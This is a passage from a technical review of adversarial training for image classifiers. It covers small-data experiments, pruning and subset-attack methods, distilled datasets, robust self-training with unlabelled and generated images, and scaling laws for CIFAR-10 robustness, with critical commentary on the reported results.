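The other main experiments use Waterbirds, a dataset on which standard training does well even with very few images. Each 256×256-pixel image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a random landscape, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. After standard training, clean error was below 10% even for the smallest training set plotted.

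Both attacks alter the bird and leave the background alone:

- The lighting attack adds one constant between −0.3 and 0.3 to every pixel value of the bird. The program tried 33 levels during training and 65 during testing.
- The blur attack averages each of the bird's pixels with its neighbours in the same row, over a width of up to 15 pixels. The program tried only even widths during training but every width during testing.

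With 20 training images, adversarial error rose as the training budget for either attack increased from zero. Susceptibility fell slightly, but clean error rose by more. Under the lighting attack, adversarial training did worse than standard training below about 200 images and better above that. Under motion blur, it did worse with 20 images but better with 50. The number of images needed for adversarial training to help evidently depends on the attack, and presumably also on how much the network learned beforehand.

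The lighting result also held for two other pretrained networks, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, and with early stopping, in which the experimenter keeps the network from the epoch with the lowest adversarial error on held-out images. With 20 training images and early stopping, the average adversarial error was 33.5% for adversarial training and 29.1% for standard training. The gap was smaller than without early stopping, so overfitting late in training explains only part of the harm.

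Clarysse and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for adversarial accuracy. A researcher could tune the perturbation budget for training in the same way, using held-out images, instead of following the usual rule of training with the budget used in testing. At 20 images, this search would have picked a budget of zero, which is standard training.

A smaller experiment used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell two hand gestures apart in infrared images. The training set had 300 images from ten people, and the test set had 200 images from ten others. Adversarial error again rose with the size of the black mask used in training. The classifier has one weight per pixel, and after adversarial training more of the weight lay on the background. The theorem would predict this, because covering part of the hand makes the classifier rely more on accidental differences elsewhere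 in the image.

### The usual small perturbations

Clarysse and colleagues tested the L-infinity and L2 attacks used in most robustness studies on Waterbirds, using a pretrained ResNet-34 and AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.2 and an L-infinity budget of 2/255. Adversarial training raised clean error but lowered adversarial error on both small and large training sets. The results above don't show that adversarial training raises adversarial error against these attacks.

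The L2 result is more informative because networks with standard training kept some adversarial accuracy at that budget, so adversarial training could have done worse. It did better, even with 20 images. At the L-infinity budget, standard training already had 100% adversarial error, so the comparison could not have shown adversarial training lowering adversarial accuracy. The same is true of most CIFAR-10 comparisons at 8/255.

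The paper has no matching test of small perturbations on reduced CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues' subset experiments partly fill this gap. They show no such reversal, and the largest training budget usually gave the highest accuracy under attack.

A 2×2 mask also lies far outside the usual perturbation budgets. Blacking out a mid-grey square changes 12 values by 0.5 each. The L2 distance is about 1.7, compared with the common budget of 0.5, and the L-infinity distance is about 16 times the common budget of 8/255. But the attacker has fewer than a thousand masks to choose from, so a result for one of these attacks is weak evidence about the other.

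### Later work

No independent group seems to have repeated the mask or Waterbirds experiments. The closest follow-up, by De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), shares two authors with the original work. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* compared adversarial training with certified training, which trains the network to minimize a provable upper bound on the loss an attack can cause. The attacker could move a CIFAR-10 image along any one of $k$ random directions, at a fixed budget of 2.5. Increasing $k$ makes it more likely that one of these directions is close to the shortest path to another class.

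As $k$ grew, certified training fell further behind adversarial training, by up to 15 points in clean error and five in adversarial error. These experiments used plenty of data, so an attack aligned with the class signal can put certified training at a disadvantage even without a shortage of images. The study supports the idea that the direction of an attack matters, but it doesn't test whether adversarial training is worse than standard training on small datasets.

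Tanner and colleagues reach a related conclusion for linear classifiers, in the limit where the number of examples and the number of input values grow in proportion. Their data contain blocks of features that differ in how useful they are and how easily an attacker can change them. Defending a direction lowers clean accuracy in some cases but not in others. The harm in Clarysse and colleagues' model is therefore an extreme case, because all the useful information lies in the one direction under attack. A photograph usually contains other evidence when a mask covers part of the object, though a network may need more than 500 images to learn to use that evidence.

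Clarysse and colleagues hypothesize that with few images one should avoid training on attacks that remove much class information, even if the model will face those same attacks later. Testing this would require training on several kinds of perturbation at each size and measuring all the resulting networks against the same masks, which they did not do.

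## Choosing which images to keep or attack

Random draws, balanced by class or not, treat every image alike. Because adversarial training is so expensive, many researchers have instead tried to pick the images that matter most. They use the word "subset" for three different operations:

| Operation | Images the model trains on | Images attacked during training |
|---|---|---|
| Data pruning | a chosen fraction | all of that fraction |
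| Subset attacks | all | a chosen fraction |
| Dataset distillation | a few synthetic images | often none |

Only pruning and distillation reduce the model's training data. If training uses 50,000 images but attacks only 5,000 of them, the network still learns from the other 45,000, so its accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy when trained on only 5,000.

Discarding images also saves more computation than leaving the same fraction unattacked. With $K$ attack steps, full adversarial training needs about $K+1$ passes through the network per image. Keeping a fraction $\rho$ of the images and attacking all of those reduces this to $\rho(K+1)$ passes per original image, while keeping every image and attacking a fraction $\rho$ reduces it to $1+\rho K$. For ten steps and a quarter of the images, this means 2.75 and 3.5 passes, respectively, instead of 11, not counting the computation needed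 to choose the images.

### Pruning by validation loss or by gradient

In *Less is More*, a workshop paper from 2023, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of pruning CIFAR-10 for adversarial training. One, Adv-GLISTER, looks for the subset that gives the trained network the lowest loss on attacked validation images, for which it holds out 10% of the training set. The other, Adv-GRAD-MATCH, looks for a subset $S$ and weights $w_i$ that minimise

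$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in S}w_i\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{full}}(\theta)\Big\|,$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss on the whole attacked training set. If the difference were zero, an update on the subset would move the parameters in the same direction as an update on everything. But the match holds only for the current parameters, so the program chooses a new subset every 20 epochs.

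They combined each rule with two common variants of adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the predictions for an image and its attacked copy differ. MART is similar but gives more weight to images the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs, under 50-step PGD at 8/255.

| Images kept | TRADES, Adv-GLISTER | TRADES, Adv-GRAD-MATCH | MART, Adv-GLISTER | MART, Adv-GRAD-MATCH |
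|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.36% | 35.88% | 30.31% | 39.39% |
| 30% | 46.06% | 45.76% | 46.25% | 47.07% |
| 50% | 48.18% | 47.85% | 48.11% | 50.61% |
| 70% | 49.36% | 49.17% | 47.15% | 51.98% |
| 100% | 51.83% | 51.83% | 52.59% | 52.59% |

The paper reports clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack only for training on 30% and 100% of the images. Pruning to 30% made each epoch up to 3.44 times faster but lowered clean accuracy by five to nine points. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.1% to about 42% with TRADES, and from 46.9% to 40% or 41% with MART. These CIFAR-10 results don't support the abstract's claim that pruning gives similar or superior results to training on the full dataset.

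The results also don't show that clever selection helps. Li and colleagues remark that random subsampling had beaten an earlier pruning rule, based on each image's loss, in clean accuracy, robustness and training efficiency. But their tables include no random subset, so readers can't tell whether either new rule does better than random selection.

Each subset held 30% of the training images, but the network may have seen far more than 15,000 different images over a 200-epoch run, because the program chose a new subset nine times. Nine random draws of 30% would together cover 96% of the training images, though chosen subsets probably overlap more than random ones. Choosing only four times in 200 epochs lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.0 points for Adv-GLISTER and 0.6 for Adv-GRAD-MATCH. A reduced dataset normally means a single fixed subset, which might lower accuracy further.

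With TRADES and Adv-GRAD-MATCH, training for 200 epochs instead of 100 recovered a little of the loss, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 42.2% to 43.6%. But 200 epochs on the subset took only about 30% less time than 100 epochs on all the images, and accuracy was still more than five points lower.

Bullet-Train, an existing method included for comparison, keeps every image and concentrates the attack computation on those near the decision boundary. With TRADES, it made training 2.16 times faster and raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points, while lowering accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.1 points. With MART, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 3.2 points. Bullet-Train saves less time than pruning but also does less damage to accuracy, which suggests that skipping many of the attacks harms a network less than removing images.

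### Keeping only the easy images

A rule from 2025 needs only one selection, before training starts. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, rank images by how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the pixels. They train an ordinary network for $E$ epochs and compute

$$h(x)=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta_e,x,y)\big\|_2,$$

where $\theta_e$ are the parameters after epoch $e$. A low score marks an easy image, usually a typical member of its class, and a high one marks an unusual or perhaps mislabelled image. Their method, EasyCore, keeps the lowest scores. The ranking is similar for different networks, so one calculation can serve several models.

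They argue that hard images lie close to other classes, and that fitting them forces the network to bend its decision boundary around them. This brings the boundary closer to easy images, which then become easier to attack. On CIFAR-10 with standard training, networks trained on the easiest 60% of images resisted attacks on easy test images better than networks trained on a random 60% or on all the images, though the attack budget was only 0.8 levels, a tenth of the usual one. Across their experiments, adversarial accuracy was up to 7% higher than with other selection methods under standard training, and up to 5% higher under TRADES.

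This agrees with *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, which found that dropping especially hard images halfway through training made networks more robust. However, easy images may be a poor choice for clean accuracy, as Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge. A network trained without unusual cats, for example, is less likely to recognise one later.

### Attacking some images and training on all

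When every image stays in the training set, the hard images are better to attack than the easy ones. In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) split the training images into two fixed sets and attacked only one. They measured an image's difficulty by how evenly an ordinary network spreads its probability over the classes, averaged over the training epochs.

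Here are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with the hardest images attacked first. Perturbations were limited to an L2 distance of 0.5, and adversarial accuracy was measured with AutoAttack.

| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 15,000 | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 25,000 | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 35,000 | 89.2% | 67.7% |
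| 50,000 | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking a tenth of the images gave three quarters of the adversarial accuracy obtained by attacking all of them, and attacking half gave 96%. Clean accuracy was highest when few images were attacked, the opposite of the pattern under pruning. The experiment was well controlled because it used a tenth of the test images to choose the checkpoint and the other nine tenths to calculate the final figures.

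Losch and colleagues found that attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking the hardest images first, on all three datasets they tried and at every size. Attacking the easiest images first worked much worse. They suspect that variety among the attacked images matters more than closeness to the decision boundary. The hardest images and random selections are both varied, while the easiest images tend to look alike.

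The preference for hard images here is consistent with EasyCore. EasyCore removes hard images from training, whereas a subset attack keeps them whichever selection rule it uses, so the network has to fit them anyway. Attacking an easy image that already lies far from the decision boundary changes little.

They also trained with attacks on only one class at a time. Adversarial accuracy on the other nine classes averaged 37.8% when only cats were attacked and 17.1% when only cars were, compared with practically zero after standard training. Visual similarity didn't predict the benefit, since 53% of trucks withstood attack after training with attacked cats, but only 35% after training with attacked cars.

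Some single-class figures look suspiciously high for the attacked class. When the program attacked only frogs, the network classified 93% of frogs correctly under attack, compared with 77% when the program attacked all images. Perhaps the network learned to associate traces of an attack with frogs, since only frog images had them during training. A weaker form of this effect could occur with any selection that draws mostly on a few classes.

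### A smaller study in which selection beat full training

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about informed choice. Their method attacks a quarter of the images in each training batch and adds the loss on those images to the loss on the whole unaltered batch. One rule selects images with probability proportional to $1/|M(x)|$, with a small constant added to prevent division by zero, where the margin $M(x)$ is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. It therefore rarely selects images that the model classifies confidently, whether correctly or wrongly. The other rule favors images whose gradients point in the same direction as the batch's average gradient.

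| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD-40 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.98% | 0.00% | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All images attacked | 97.78% | 91.14% | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Random quarter | 97.37% | 88.98% | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 98.11% | 91.25% | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 98.26% | 90.77% | 73.48% | 32.19% |

On CIFAR-10 the margin rule beat a random quarter by ten points and even did slightly better than attacking everything. There are several reasons to doubt this result:

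- The baseline is weak. Full adversarial training reached 38.0% under PGD, while the network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% back in 2017, and the full TRADES run of Li and colleagues had 51.8%.
- The attack looks weak as well. The network with standard training kept 11.55% accuracy at 8/255, where AutoAttack normally leaves nothing. Ye and colleagues announce a test with AutoAttack but give no results from it.
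- The random baseline behaved oddly. Attacking fewer images usually raises clean accuracy, as it did for Losch and colleagues, but here clean accuracy fell by more than seven points. Something other than the choice of images may have gone wrong in that run.
- They list one figure per method, without any spread between runs.

On MNIST the margin rule's lead over full adversarial training amounts to 11 test images out of 10,000.

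The time saved was also modest. Training on CIFAR-10 took 199 minutes instead of 256, a speed-up of about 1.3, although the paper describes it as nearly two. Because the program chooses afresh in every batch, it eventually attacks almost every image. Attacking a random quarter of each batch would leave only 0.3% of the images unattacked after 20 epochs. Losch and colleagues fixed the attacked set in advance, so their experiment is a better test of how many attacked images a network needs in training.

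In *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) attacked only the images whose predicted class changed when they added random noise or a few grid lines, which was 30–40% of the training set. After every two ordinary updates, they made one on attacked images. With one-step FGSM attacks, CIFAR-10 training became 1.98 times faster and adversarial accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.5%. At the same attack budget, 4/255, Tsipras and colleagues had measured 57.8% after multi-step adversarial training. An accuracy of 86% probably means that the attack missed most of the adversarial examples, so the small drop isn't good evidence that attacking only those images was harmless.

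### Distilled datasets

Dataset distillation doesn't choose images at all. A program starts with a handful of synthetic images and adjusts their pixels until a network trained on them does well on real data. If $\theta^*(X)$ are the parameters after training on the synthetic set $X$, the aim is

$$\min_X\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,L\big(\theta^*(X),x,y\big),$$

where the average runs over real images. Solving this directly would mean retraining a network after every adjustment, so most methods use a substitute. Gradient matching makes the synthetic images produce similar gradients to the real ones. Trajectory matching makes training on them move the parameters along a similar path.

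Wu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *DD-RobustBench*, measured how well networks trained on such sets resist attack. They tested nine distillation methods with 1 to 50 synthetic images per class, which for CIFAR-10 means 10 to 500 images in all. They used standard training only, so the benchmark doesn't show how well distilled images work for adversarial training. Some of their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack were:

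| Training set | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images, gradient matching | 29.73% | 23.48% | 18.19% | 10.25% |
| 500 images, gradient matching | 55.08% | 30.03% | 13.38% | 1.49% |
| 10 images, trajectory matching | 45.74% | 29.25% | 16.41% | 3.88% |
| 500 images, trajectory matching | 70.45% | 40.12% | 17.41% | 1.31% |
| all 50,000 real images | 84.45% | 41.76% | 12.44% | 0.49% |

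They conclude that distilled datasets generally give more robust models than the originals, and that smaller distilled sets often do better than larger ones. This is mostly true of the CIFAR-10 figures at 2/255 and above, but at 1/255 the full dataset beats all four distilled sets in the table.

Their main measure of robustness is the drop rate, the share of clean accuracy that an attack destroys:

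$$\text{drop rate}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The drop rate makes poor classifiers look robust. At 1/255 it is 21% for the ten gradient-matched images and 51% for the full dataset, even though the network trained on the ten images classifies far fewer attacked images correctly. A classifier that labels everything "cat" would have a perfect drop rate of zero, and at 4/255 it would roughly match the best row of the table.

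The ten distilled images also differ from CIFAR-10 in being both synthetic and few, and the main tables include no real subsets of the same size to separate the two effects. Networks trained on ten images may resist weak attacks because they never learn the faint features that these attacks exploit. The result was reversed on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. At 2/255, networks trained on the full dataset had 2.65% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.07% for those trained on the largest distilled set. Both were close to zero under AutoAttack.

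A second benchmark, *BEARD* (2024), also found that robustness, measured by its own score, fell as the number of synthetic images per class rose. Neither result means that practitioners should train on ten images to gain robustness.

More recent methods build robustness into the synthetic images. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) records the path that parameters take during adversarial training on the real data, smooths it, and designs images that reproduce it. Ordinary training on those images then gives some robustness without further attacks. The method still requires computationally heavy adversarial training on the full dataset first, but many later models can reuse the resulting images.

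In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) focus on the synthetic images with the smallest margin under attack and push the classes apart in the network's internal representation. Adversarial accuracy was 2.8% better than with earlier robust distillation, averaged over six attacks and several datasets. They warn that models trained on distilled data can remain highly vulnerable and that results depend on the attack and its settings.

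The theoretical case for choosing the images with the smallest margins is weaker than the experimental evidence. Raising the lowest margin from −5 to −4 leaves adversarial accuracy unchanged, and if the image is mislabelled, raising it may even do harm. A small improvement matters only for images whose margins are just below zero.

### Whether a selected subset can stand for the full set

A random subset is a smaller sample from the same distribution, so its average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the full training set. Selection breaks this link. If each draw picks image $i$ out of $N$ with probability $p_i$, the average over $n$ draws

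$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\frac{L_i}{Np_i}$$

restores the right expected value by giving less weight to images that the rule favours. The margin rule of Ye and colleagues has no such weights, so it trains for a different goal, one in which borderline images count for more. No weighting can repair EasyCore's subset, because its hardest images have a probability of zero. The test set still contains such images at the usual rate.

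Selecting images by difficulty can also shift the mix of classes. On CIFAR-10, cats, dogs, birds and deer are the hardest classes and cars and trucks the easiest, so the selection will favour animals or vehicles unless it sets a quota for each class.

Selection also uses information that a small dataset would not contain. EasyCore needs a network trained on all the images to rank them, gradient matching needs the gradient of the full set, and distillation compresses all 50,000 images into a few. The resulting accuracy may be useful to someone who has the full dataset and wants to save time, but it overstates, or at least does not show, what someone with only 5,000 labelled images could achieve. For the same reason, a curve of accuracy against the fraction kept combines the effect of dataset size with that of the selection rule. With MART, going from 10% to 30% of the images added 16 points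 under Adv-GLISTER and 8 under Adv-GRAD-MATCH, so neither gain measures the effect of the extra 10,000 images alone.

Subset attacks have the best evidence as a way to save time. Attacking only half of CIFAR-10 lowered adversarial accuracy by less than three points and did not lower clean accuracy. Pruned sets lose more accuracy, and distilled sets are far from an adequate substitute for the full data. Using a selected subset to compare defences carries an extra risk, because a defence that works by emphasising borderline images helps less when the easy ones have already been removed. Comparison with a random subset of the same size, using the same training and testing, would show how much of any result comes from the selection.

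## Adding data beyond the full training set

The subset experiments stop at 50,000 images, the size of the full CIFAR-10 training set, but they suggest that adversarial accuracy will keep rising as researchers add data. They also suggest, as Raghunathan and colleagues predicted, that the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training will disappear. Since 2019, researchers have tested both predictions by adding unlabelled photographs or computer-generated images, about 300 million of them in the largest runs.

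### Stability needs no labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of a dataset, but much of what a model must learn in adversarial training does not depend on them. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain this with a bound that Clarysse and colleagues also use, in which adversarial error is at most clean error plus susceptibility. Susceptibility depends only on how a model's predictions differ between an image and its altered copies, so unlabelled images can help reduce it, and only the clean-error term needs labels.

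*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that unlabelled examples can close the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. The learner then multiplies each unlabelled example by its predicted label and averages the results. If a third of the predictions are wrong, the signal in this average is a third of what it would be with correct labels ($\tfrac23-\tfrac13$), but the noise still shrinks as the sample grows. The theorem requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the matching theorem for labelled ones, although both constants are probably loose.

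Irrelevant images increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data belongs to the two classes, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant examples. If half the data is relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples and four times as many examples in total.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for neural networks:

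1. Train a network on the labelled images with standard training.
2. Let it label the unlabelled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

The first network does not have to be robust, because nobody attacks the images it labels. For the third step they used the TRADES loss,

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

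where $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and KL measures how far two such lists differ. Only the first term contains the label.

The extra photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of its images don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each CIFAR-10 class. They excluded images close to any in the test set. This added 500,000 unlabelled images to the original 50,000 training images.

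| Training at 8/255 | Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50,000 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 550,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Standard self-training | 550,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

The extra images raised both clean and adversarial accuracy. In the last two rows, where both networks were trained on the same images, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was 6.7 points below that of the standard one. On the original 50,000 images, standard training reached about 96.0%, so the gap was around 11 points, though this comparison is rough because the TRADES network had a different architecture. The gap narrowed nearly entirely because the adversarially trained network improved, as standard training had little left to gain.

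Carmon and colleagues report that adding 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the benefit of adding 500,000. They call this diminishing returns, but it is roughly what a constant gain per doubling of the data would produce, since the training set grows from 50,000 to 150,000 images (1.6 doublings) and then to 550,000 (another 1.9). They warn that tuning problems make the trend hard to judge.

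Unlike adding new images, altering the existing ones with AutoAugment or a method that blanks out patches added essentially nothing to adversarial accuracy, though both methods helped standard training considerably.

### How much the missing labels matter

SVHN allows a better test, because its makers supply 531,000 extra labelled images besides the core training set of 73,000. Carmon and colleagues trained with and without the extra labels, at a budget of 4/255:

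| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Removing 531,000 labels reduced adversarial accuracy by only 0.4 points, so nearly all the benefit came from the images rather than their labels. The images are real photographs of the same kind as the core set, though somewhat easier, so adding them is probably the closest thing to extending a subset curve with fresh data.

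Zhai and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 images and hid some of the labels. With 10,000 labelled images, adversarial training reached 37.5% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Adding the other 40,000 without labels raised this to 42.5%, and labelling all 50,000 gave 50.0%. Unlabelled images helped less than on SVHN, perhaps because a network trained on so few CIFAR-10 images labels the rest poorly. Their method also takes pseudo-labels from the network while it is still learning, whereas Carmon and colleagues take them from a standard network trained beforehand. With that approach and the 500,000 extra images, 8,000 labels were enough to beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently tested the same idea on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

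The supply of suitable photographs is limited, though. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) selected images from the same collection and found that increasing their number from 200,000 to 500,000 raised adversarial accuracy by 1.83 points. Because the best matches are selected first, each additional image is less likely to show one of the ten classes.

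### Training on generated images

A generative model can supply any number of new images. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Researchers usually train the generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generate new images, label them with a standard classifier if the generator does not produce labels, and then train adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images.

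In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) drew 15 million images from a diffusion model and kept the 10 million that a second network scored as most realistic. Their loss gave real images a weight of 0.4 and generated ones 0.6. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, a Wide ResNet's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 60.6%, slightly above the 59.5% reached with Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 photographs. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.0%. A ResNet-18 trained with generated images reached 55.7% adversarial accuracy, compared with 53.4% for a network with 16 times as many parameters trained without them.

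Results depended heavily on the generator. With images from StyleGAN, an older kind of generator, the Wide ResNet reached only 52.5% adversarial accuracy, worse than with no generated images. Sehwag and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on one million generated images and no real ones. Its adversarial accuracy on the real test set ranged from 32.4% to 53.1% depending on the generator, compared with 48.7% after training on the 50,000 real images.

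A million images from a diffusion model can be more useful for adversarial training than the 50,000 photographs the model was trained on, even though they add no new photographs. The model's design contains assumptions about what images look like, which help it generate plausible examples that fall between its training images. The adversarially trained network then learns those assumptions from the generated images.

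The generated images are still not equivalent to new CIFAR-10 images. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that distinguished diffusion images from real ones with 98.3% accuracy. Once an attacker could perturb the images even slightly, the two kinds became almost impossible to tell apart, which may explain why diffusion images work so well for adversarial training. The labels are also imperfect, since three good classifiers disagreed on up to 10% of the generated images.

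The gains were smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, generated images raised adversarial accuracy from 27.8% to 31.2%. On a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet, they raised it only from 28.1% to 28.4%. The ImageNet result is weak evidence about the effect of large additions, because the 400,000 generated images increased that training set by only a third.

### The clean-accuracy cost with millions of generated images

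Sehwag and colleagues ran the most direct test of the prediction that, with enough data, adversarial training will no longer reduce clean accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on 2,000 to 10 million StyleGAN images, using standard or adversarial training, and compared clean accuracy. One version of the experiment used all ten classes, and the other used only automobiles and trucks. With few images, adversarial training gave clearly lower clean accuracy than standard training. As the training set grew, the gap kept shrinking for ten classes and almost disappeared for two.

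All the training images were generated, and testing was mainly on another 100,000 StyleGAN images. Every added image is therefore a fresh draw from the test distribution, as the theory assumes, but that distribution is StyleGAN's and not CIFAR-10's. StyleGAN images may well be easier to classify, with fewer unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects.

The attack was also mild, using only four PGD steps to keep the computation manageable. This makes adversarial training less demanding and probably reduces the resulting loss of accuracy. In the two-class version, an accuracy close to 100% for both methods would leave little room for any difference. The experiment therefore shows that a shortage of images can cause almost all of the accuracy loss measured on a small training set, but it does not show that this is true for CIFAR-10 at full attack strength.

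### More images, larger networks and better generators

Results improved quickly after 2021, but researchers changed several things at once. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, found that a better method of sampling images from a diffusion model raised both clean and adversarial accuracy. Their best network, with 267 million parameters, reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

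*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a set of one million images, the 20% that a standard classifier labelled most confidently out of five million. This selection favours easy, typical images, which matters for anyone who reuses the set.

Prach and Lampert extended their subset curves past 50,000 images with a million generated images from Wang and colleagues. Certified robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 36/255 kept rising for every kind of model they tried, but the gains eventually faded for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. They attribute this to the unchanged network size and perhaps to the lower quality of generated images. Another team, which designed its training more carefully, reached 78.1% with a million generated images, compared with 62% for Prach and Lampert's convolutional network on the original training set. That team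 filtered its images with a model trained on 940 million others, so the filtering added a good deal of outside information.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to separate the effects of network size, number of images and image quality. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images from seven generator settings. In nearly all runs, they used each image only once.

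They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. One of their formulas for the loss under attack, with $N$ parameters, $D$ images and an FID of $F$, is

$$\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{t}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+F)^{s}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains no matter how large the network and the image set become, but better images lower it. With constants fitted on some generators, the formula predicted the loss well for two others.

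Under the fitted law, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. When the images are poor, extra computation is better used on a larger network. Bartoldson and colleagues applied this rule to train a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% adversarial accuracy, about one point higher than Wang and colleagues' network, at less than a third of its size. Their largest run used 300 million different generated images and reached 73.71% adversarial and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7% adversarial and 93.27% clean accuracy.

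The law also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the paper's largest run.

The figure of 90% is less certain than the fit suggests. A simpler formula in the same paper, a power law without a permanent term, predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations for one generator, while the formula above gives a lower limit of 0.56 for the same generator. Both fit the existing runs, so the plateau depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. FID is also a doubtful measure of quality. Sehwag and colleagues found that StyleGAN had a slightly better FID than their diffusion model, although its images were far less useful. Bartoldson and colleagues used only diffusion models and close relatives, for which FID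 may be more reliable.

Human performance provides some independent evidence for a limit. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's adversarial accuracy is 79.49%.

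Three colleagues are a small sample, and the close match with the predicted 90% may be partly luck. But the invalid images matter for both forecasts. If a perturbation of 8/255 can make a horse look like a deer, 100% adversarial accuracy is not a sensible target. Preliminary results in the paper suggest that attacks during training also create such images. If so, adversarial training teaches the network some wrong labels, and more data would not fix that.

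### Where CIFAR-10 stands in 2026

The 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. Bunzel lists a higher AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28% with 93.6% clean accuracy, for a network of the same architecture that other researchers modified with a method called MeanSparse after training. RobustBench probably ranks this network lower because the leaderboard uses the lowest accuracy under any known attack, not only AutoAttack. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind current research.

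Bunzel's average clean-accuracy drop of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 covers models from 2018 to 2024, so it does not represent the drop for today's models. Robust models published in 2020 had an average clean accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 91.4% for those from 2024. Only 41 of the 96 models have a reference with the same architecture, and their average drop is 7.9 points. For the others, the reference accuracy comes from a related network.

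For the largest networks, this borrowing matters a good deal. Nobody seems to have published the clean accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture and the same generated images as the 73.71% network. The possible substitutes give very different costs:

| Standard model used for comparison | Its clean accuracy | Cost for the network with 93.68% |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's standard model | 94.78% | 1.1 points |
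| WideResNet-40-8, Bunzel's substitute for the larger WideResNet-70-16 | 95.34% | 1.7 points |
| Carmon and colleagues' standard self-training | 96.4% | 2.7 points |
| Best standard model in Bunzel's list | 99.50% | 5.8 points |

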